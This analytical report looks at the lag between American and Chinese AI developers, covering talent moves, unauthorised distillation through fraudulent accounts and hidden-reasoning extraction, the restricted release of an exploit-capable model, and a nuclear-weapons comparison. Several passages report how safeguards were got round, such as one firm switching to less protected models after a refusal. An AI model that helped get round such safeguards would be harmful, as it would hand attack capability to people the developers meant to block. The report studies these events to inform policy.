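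Know-how moves easily between companies inside China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) counts more than 100 senior engineers and executives who left the largest internet companies within a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's AI division, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Competitors can therefore acquire what one Chinese company has learned by hiring its staff. This makes it harder for a restriction to isolate Chinese followers from one another, although only about a dozen companies can still afford heavy pretraining.

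Both governments restrict movement, with different effects on the lag. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026). The rules keep know-how in China, including what returning researchers bring, but make it harder for researchers there to pick up news from colleagues abroad. The Straits Times adds that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers.

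The United States has for years refused visas to some Chinese students and researchers with ties to institutions connected to the military. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment argue that uncertainty over visas and a climate of suspicion have made it harder for Chinese researchers to stay. These limits may keep some knowledge from leaving, but they could shorten the lag if they send home people who would have worked for American companies. Pay used to be a strong reason to stay. Ho calculated in April 2026 that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. In September, the head of Carnegie China said that Chinese pay had come fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

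### What copying costs in other industries

In a 1981 study, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected data on 48 new products from American companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, legally imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it, on average, and took about 70% as long. The figures came from actual imitations for 34 of the products and from the innovating companies' estimates for the rest.

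Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation. For one in seven, it was no cheaper than the original, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents didn't disclose. Patents usually added little protection. They typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and for about half the innovations they delayed competitors by less than a few months, but for about 15% they delayed the first competitor by four years or more.

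The 70% counts from the start of the imitator's own research, which may begin before the innovator has finished, so it isn't a lag. In 1985, Mansfield published data from 100 American companies on how fast information leaks. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had details of the product or process itself within about a year.

Together, the two studies show how much an early start matters. Suppose a company spends 36 months developing a product, and a competitor hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once. The competitor needs 70% as long, or about 25 months, so it finishes in month 40, only four months after the first company. If it had heard nothing until the launch, it would have finished about 25 months behind. Rivals released reasoning models soon after o1, but they may have started before OpenAI announced it,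 so the short gap doesn't prove that copying such a model takes only a few months.

The percentages may not carry over to AI, because building a model is different from opening a chemical plant. Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, which a company has to pay for however much it knows about the product. But most AI developers also have to pay for a large training run before they have anything to sell, and knowing the leader's method doesn't eliminate that cost.

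### Why a tenfold compute gap remains

Ho doubts that copying innovations can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because leaders copy too. They read Chinese papers and hire researchers from universities and smaller companies. If both sides learn equally from each other, both become more efficient and the compute ratio stays the same.

Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and secret methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective advantage is thirtyfold, so the lag formula gives 18.6 months if efficiency and compute each triple every year. If the follower learns all of those methods, the advantage falls to tenfold and the lag to 12.6 months. Learning the leader's methods can't reduce the lag further, because the follower still has only a tenth of the compute.

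Followers do have one advantage over the leader, because they don't have to repeat its failed experiments. This could be valuable, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. By Cottier's estimates, OpenAI used about four times as much compute on GPT-3 in total as on the final run. A follower that needed no experiments could therefore save three quarters of the total, worth almost eight months in the formula. But Meta, following with OPT-175B, still used three and a half times as much compute in total as on the final run. That saved about 14% compared with OpenAI, worth less than a month. Both ratios are very uncertain, but Ho's evidence from 2025 also suggests that followers save little this way, since MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

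Copying may matter more for stopping the gap from growing. If a follower learned nothing from others, and its own research only doubled its efficiency each year while the leader's tripled, a tenfold compute gap would put it 15.4 months behind rather than 12.6. That lag would grow by 2.7 months for every year that the leader's methods pulled further ahead. If AI Under Heaven and Cottier are right about how much followers take from others' successes and papers, copying is a large part of why followers stay close to the leader.

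A follower also needs to do some research of its own to use other people's. Mansfield found that companies and countries that spend more on research adopt technology from elsewhere faster, because their researchers can judge what is worth copying and improve on it. Chip controls may therefore slow followers in two ways, by shrinking their training runs and by leaving them less compute to test what they read.

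In most recent measurements, the lag is well below the 12.6 months that a tenfold compute gap would produce if methods were fully shared. The assumed growth rates may be too low, but Ho thinks a more promising explanation is that followers train on answers from the leader's models.

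## Training on the leader's outputs

A follower that can query the leader's model can collect its outputs and train on them, without having to work out from papers or former employees how the model was made. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

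### How distillation works

Suppose a follower wants a model better at repairing software. It gathers many broken programs and asks the leader's model to fix each one and, if possible, to include the reasoning that led to the fix. It tests the answers and throws out failures and duplicates. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Often it adds reinforcement learning on new repairs, scored by the same tests.

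The leader's model can also help clean training data and grade the follower's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite in another programming language.

Distillation takes little compute because the leader has already done the search for working solutions. If a follower's model solves some type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning alone takes about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. At 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt, that is 10 million tokens per success. A stronger model that nearly always solves the problem supplies a worked solution for about 10,000 tokens. If training on such solutions raises the follower's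 success rate to one in ten, its own reinforcement learning then takes a hundredth as many tokens per success.

The data needn't cost much either. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. Epoch AI calculates that this comes to around 4 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, that much text would cost $80,000.

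Stealing the leader's weights would give the follower the finished model, whereas distillation gives it only samples of how that model answers the questions the follower asks. To use those samples, the follower still needs a good model of its own to train, and some abilities will carry over badly. But distillation is harder to prevent than theft, because a company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded computers, while selling access to a model requires sending its outputs to customers. CNAS points out that American companies' spending on protecting their weights does nothing to stop distillation.

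### What the experiments show

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek's own work. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, and Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the GPQA science questions:

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
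| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

("Active" parameters are those R1 uses for any one token. It has many more in total.)

The smallest Qwen model scores 10 points lower than the largest on MATH, 28 lower on GPQA and 44 lower on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

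The table doesn't give the models' scores before distillation. Hindustan Times reports a before-and-after comparison from a study published in July 2026. A small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This threefold improvement is on a single test, and it doesn't show how much compute the follower saves. Estimating that requires knowing how much more compute a model trained without distillation would need to get the same score.

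In Epoch AI's comparison, the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute for their GPQA scores and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores. Ho is suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests and looks for cases where a distilled model keeps about 95% of its teacher's performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques used, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what it saved in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

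From this, Ho guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy, and savings in tokens or parameters don't translate directly into savings in compute. The experiments also differ from what a Chinese company would want to do with an American model. DeepSeek had full access to R1 and was making smaller models. A follower building a flagship wants a model as good as the teacher, and sees only what the teacher's owner lets it see.

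Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, whom Ho cites, points out that a model needs large amounts of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower therefore still has to build the practice problems and pay for the compute.

### The alleged scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five. The February figures for each company come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

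| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
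| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. According to CNAS, Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges in the first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 40 to 100 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its small models. At the same length per exchange, 190 million exchanges would contain about 2 to 5 trillion tokens.

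Not all of that was training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but others may only have served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. But the count leaves out exchanges that Anthropic failed to detect and transcripts that SenseTime bought from data vendors. Better detection could also explain part of the increase since February.

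Only Anthropic can see this traffic in full, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have also reported campaigns against their own models. In April 2026, the White House said in a memorandum that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later named six Chinese companies in a joint report and called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) found Chinese academic and industry papers that describe how to distil leading models, including without permission.

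Resemblance between models is weaker evidence. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have picked this up from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the internet, without their developers deliberately collecting another company's outputs. Epoch AI also mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's.

The three companies accused in February had not replied to questions when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Several leading Chinese developers have since disputed that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing has rejected the American agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics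 of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the United States is treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security.

After the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned chips and illicitly obtained data, a group of American technology companies rejected the charge that Kimi rested on stolen material. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, their letter asked policymakers not to conflate distillation with "unlawful misappropriation". OpenAI signed it a few days later, although it has itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Those positions are compatible if OpenAI objects to how a company gets the data. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Anthropic also alleges fraud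 involving stolen credit cards and login details.

### What distillation is worth in months

IFP has made the most detailed estimate. According to ChinaTalk, it found that distillation erases about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American developers should gain from their extra compute. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. That is a similar proportion but slightly fewer months.

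If distillation makes the follower's compute go g times as far, the effective compute ratio in the lag formula falls from 16 to 16/g. Halving the lag takes a fourfold gain, and each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

| Gain in efficiency from distillation | Months recovered | Lag that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 8.4 | 4.6 |
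| 10 times | 10.8 | 2.2 |

Ho's "several-fold" is consistent with IFP's estimate of fourfold, but it would also be consistent with threefold or sixfold. The two estimates also aren't independent, because IFP calibrated its figure partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments, which Ho uses too.

Distillation can't produce a fourfold gain by saving compute on reinforcement learning alone. Suppose reinforcement learning took half of a follower's compute, about the share it takes at American developers, and distillation made all of it unnecessary. The follower would still need half as much compute as before, a twofold gain worth about three months. A fourfold gain requires saving three quarters of the total, so distillation would also have to reduce the compute used for pretraining or failed experiments. It may do so, since results from the small Qwen models suggest that distillation can make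 up for some pretraining, but nobody has shown this for a flagship model.

IFP's result also agrees with the lag that researchers measure, since 13 months minus 6.5 leaves 6.5. This agreement gives the result only limited support, because the measured lag was already well known and experiments that allow gains of two to six times can be made to fit several answers. The 13 months are uncertain too. Different rates of algorithmic progress give a range of 10 to 19 months, so a measured lag of 6.5 months leaves 3.5 to 12.5 months to explain. ChinaTalk's author thinks release dates understate the American lead by about two months, which would reduce the amount to explain. Distillation accounts for only part of that amount, alongside other causes such as published methods and training data that gets cheaper with time.

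The history of the lag is another reason for caution. If Anthropic's counts reflect a real increase, Chinese companies were distilling far more in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, yet their lag in general capability had not clearly shrunk. The extra data may have brought little improvement or only offset a growing shortage of chips. Some of it must also have gone into models that weren't out yet.

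Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that no outsider has the model, the distilled data or the company's other training data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test results doesn't settle the question, because the results fit more than one explanation. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and badly on abstract puzzles, which could be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

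CNAS argues that such competitive companies wouldn't go to the trouble of distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is convincing evidence that distillation helps, but the data is so cheap that distillation would be worthwhile even if it saved only a month. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company couldn't say exactly how large they were. Overall, the evidence fits a gain of about three to eight months, and IFP's figure is in the upper half of that range.

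### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies have been hiding their models' reasoning for some time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that OpenAI didn't show its models' reasoning by default when it accused DeepSeek of extracting it to build R1, and that Google later stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. Outsiders thereby lost a useful source, since some of the early public research on reasoning models had used Gemini's reasoning.

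According to Hindustan Times, it emerged in August 2026 that Chinese companies could still get at the hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to stop this, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering the reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation so that it can ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity. It has also begun to charge for requests that its model identifies as distillation and refuses.

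Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The measures may cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue. If they work, its American competitors also benefit from the longer lead, without losing that revenue.

A 90% cut to the 190 million exchanges in the September report would still leave 19 million, more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models. Exchanges without the full reasoning are less useful, so the loss of useful data is larger than these percentages. But the lead time gained will be much less than 90% of the time distillation saved followers. If the measures reduced a fourfold gain to a twofold one, the lag would grow by about three months, bringing it close to the upper estimate of nine months in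 Tom's Hardware.

The effect would also take time to appear. Followers keep the data they have already collected, although it becomes less useful as the leader's models improve. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so once one company has distilled an American model well, the others can learn from its model without contacting an American company.

Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. In mathematics the answer may be a single number, so the reasoning is nearly everything worth copying. In programming the customer has to receive the code and can usually see the steps the model took. A follower can also check the code by running it. ChinaTalk points out that programming is also where Chinese companies seem to have copied most and are closest to American ones.

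Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. They can also switch to another model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it thought were less protected. So a skill is only as hard to copy as it is from the least protected model that has it. This is partly why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation. But privacy rules and other legal limits restrict what they can tell one another, and when a customer reaches a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the developer may see little of the traffic.

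RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. If a follower can save $50 million of compute by spending $2 million on data, it would still save money even at ten times the data price. Uren was already pessimistic in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

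RAND thinks broader policy tools might be needed, and the American government has begun to prepare some. In the April memorandum, it promised to help companies defend themselves and to take steps to hold the foreign entities accountable. The day before the memorandum came out, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. IFP wants the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and other agencies to help as well.

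Some evidence suggests that political pressure can change a company's behaviour. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he also doubted whether copying Claude could ever put ByteDance ahead. ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic or the American agencies have accused. But it has a large business abroad to protect and more chips than most of its Chinese competitors, so it can more easily do without distillation.

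## What holding a model back has bought

Withholding a model from the public makes distillation much harder, because only a few trusted customers can query it. It also keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In both cases, enough dates are public to estimate when others caught up.

### GPT-2

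On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a model that could write coherent paragraphs after being trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for not releasing the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company released a version with 124 million parameters instead. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

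In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions of the model, with time between them to study the risks and benefits. By August it had released the version with 774 million parameters. OpenAI (2019) planned to release the full model a few months later, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version gave it reason not to.

That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They followed OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Other developers had released larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

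If OpenAI had published the full model in February, anyone could have downloaded it that day. The restriction delayed people who wanted a model of that size by about six months, or somewhat longer if the copy was worse than the original. After August it added very little delay. OpenAI had already published the method, and a great many groups could raise $50,000, so one of them was likely to succeed early.

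### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic was most worried about exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into or take control of it. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

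Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Many partners also use the model to write patches and check new software before releasing it.

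The purpose was to let defenders start work "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available", as Carlini and colleagues put it. On the day of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Anthropic predicted in its announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, that hacking capabilities like its model's would soon spread. They had come from general improvements in programming and reasoning rather than from training aimed at hacking, and every other leading developer was pursuing the same improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was getting "similar results" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

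Several forecasts of how long followers would take to catch up can be turned into dates. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 6 to 18 months in April, and in June the company estimated 6 to 12. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes Andrew Strait of UK AISI, who thought open-source models might be only five to seven months behind. In July, scaling01 extended the trends in ECI scores and got about 7 to 14 months.

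| Forecast | Who would match Mythos Preview | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Another AI company, at hacking | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Anthropic, June | Many other AI companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Strait, June | Open-source models, at hacking | September to November 2026 |
| scaling01, July | Chinese models, in general capability | October 2026 to June 2027 |

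Strait was describing the lag in general, so his dates assume that it also applies to Mythos Preview.

### When others arrived

OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic had predicted. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

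That comparison understates Anthropic's lead, because UK AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the newer version is better, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

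Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses the hacking version of the ECI, built from about fifteen benchmarks. It puts the version of Mythos Preview that partners received about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. If OpenAI had then improved at the usual pace, it would have needed about another four months to catch up. *How good is Mythos?* instead puts Mythos Preview exactly on trend, using the benchmark CyberGym, where it scores 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scores 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, so the benchmark can't separate them. Epoch AI is probably right, since newer and harder tests of exploit writing show a large gap.

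OpenAI had probably passed Mythos Preview by late 2026. Its GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks on which Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that scores were comparable across developers, but Anthropic notes that each developer's models were tested on different tasks.

Axios concluded from GPT-5.5's result that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version and let only vetted defenders use a version with fewer limits. GPT-5.5 therefore didn't give most attackers the capabilities Anthropic was withholding, though keeping those capabilities from them now depended on two companies instead of one.

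Anthropic itself released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. The model had safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. Since then it has mainly restricted what the public can do with these models. With its safeguards turned off, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%.

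Nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model in this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July, less than 16 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. That success rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 97% for a model that succeeds three times in ten. But a real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

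Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The Decoder reports that the model couldn't reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking by October. It lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from 16 October leads to mid-March to mid-April, so it's unclear whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview or only the models just before it. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's earlier release date, it more likely matched only those earlier models. But on 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This test differs from Anthropic's but is close to the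 work that Opus 4.6 nearly always failed at. The lead over downloadable models was probably less than seven months for this kind of exploit, but it may not be over for harder ones.

In general capability, scaling01's central estimates for matching Mythos Preview were 23 December for Moonshot, 31 December for Zhipu and 7 March 2027 from the trend for Chinese models as a whole. At the start of December, all three dates were still in the future. ChinaTalk estimated that month that Chinese models lagged by six to seven months, which would put them level with American models released in May or June. Fable 5 came out in June with an ECI score of about 160, almost the same as the 161 that scaling01 estimates for Mythos Preview. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore consistent with a match around the end of the year, though a general estimate of the lag can't precisely date when a particular model is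 matched.

### How much of the lead the restriction caused

These dates show how long followers took to catch up, but not how much Anthropic delayed them by holding the model back, because nobody can observe when they would have caught up if Anthropic had released it immediately. We can still set rough limits on that delay, and those limits differ greatly for OpenAI, developers of open-weight models, and people who only want to use a model for an attack.

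The restriction did almost nothing to delay OpenAI. Altman was already reporting similar results in April, and GPT-5.5 came out too soon afterwards for OpenAI to have learned much from using Mythos Preview.

Developers of open-weight models could have started querying Mythos Preview on 7 April if Anthropic had released it to everyone. Instead they had to wait until 9 June to query Fable 5. Even if they learned everything from Anthropic's models, the wait would have delayed them by only nine weeks. The real delay was probably shorter, because they also do their own research and could query GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

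The restriction was mainly meant to stop attackers, and it may have gained much more time against them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview generally without effective safeguards, attackers could have rented it on 7 April. Instead, attackers who couldn't get round the safeguards on American models had to wait almost four months for an open-weight model that could sometimes complete the network attack, and up to seven months for one that could write the Firefox exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview accounts for the first nine weeks of that delay, and the rest depended on Fable 5's safeguards. Withholding the model gained less time if the alternative was an April release with imperfect safeguards that stopped some attackers.

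Comparing Mythos Preview with models that developers released normally would not give a reliable estimate of the missing date, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Open-weight models usually take four to seven months to catch up at hacking, according to UK AISI. If they stayed that far behind the trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview even if it had not been withheld. A twelve-month gap therefore need not be an effect of withholding it. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend could also be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, and that uncertainty is much larger than any delay that nine weeks of withholding could have caused.

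It's also hard to tell how much defenders gained from having the model first. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline and 262% more in May, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the best models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But part of the increase in reported flaws may have come from the extra money spent on searching, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Defenders might have found many of the same flaws with public models and the same budget. Withholding Mythos Preview may have helped them more by preventing attackers from using its ability to exploit those flaws.

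Even a flaw that a partner finds immediately can stay open for months. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so the details of one reported on 7 April could stay private until 20 August, more than three weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The Firefox result adds another difficulty, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Users are then safe only if they get the update before someone turns the fix into an exploit.

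## Catch-up in nuclear weapons

Governments have restricted nuclear weapons technology for eight decades by keeping designs secret, cutting off allies and controlling exports of equipment, whereas AI restrictions are only a few years old. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union followed 49 months later, on 29 August 1949 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

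A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, also fuses light ones and can be hundreds of times as powerful. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the following years for both kinds, though some of the start dates are approximate:

| Country | Programme began | First fission test | Lag behind the US | Time from start to test | First thermonuclear test | Lag behind the US |
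|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 3 years | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | 4 years | 1953 | 1 year |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 7 years | 5 years | 1957 | 5 years |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 years | 5 years | 1968 | 16 years |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 years | 9 years | 1967 | 15 years |

Much of the lag is time a country spent without a weapons programme. France tested its bomb 15 years after the United States, but for ten of those years it wasn't trying to build one. Once they started, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each took four or five years, compared with three for the United States. The companies in Mansfield's study usually copied a product in about 70% of the time it took to develop. These three countries took 130 to 170% as long as the leader, even though they knew from the start that a bomb would work. The American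 project had far more money and industry behind it, which probably explains much of the difference.

The Soviet Union cut its lag to one year with the hydrogen bomb, but its 1953 device wasn't a full equivalent of the American one. The Soviets first tested a comparable design in November 1955, three years after the American test. China tested a hydrogen bomb three years after its first fission weapon and overtook France, which took eight years.

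### The Soviet Union's four years

Soviet leaders knew about the American and British project long before the first test. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, drew Stalin's attention to it in early 1942, according to *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of Holloway's 1994 history of the Soviet programme. American secrecy also provided a clue. Another review, *Stalin and the Bomb*, recounts that the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from American journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

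During the war the Soviet Union ran only a small project. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. One KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin gave the project enormous priority. Proof that the bomb worked therefore helped the Soviet programme mainly by bringing it money and staff rather than knowledge, much as GPT-3 led Google and DeepMind to build similar models.

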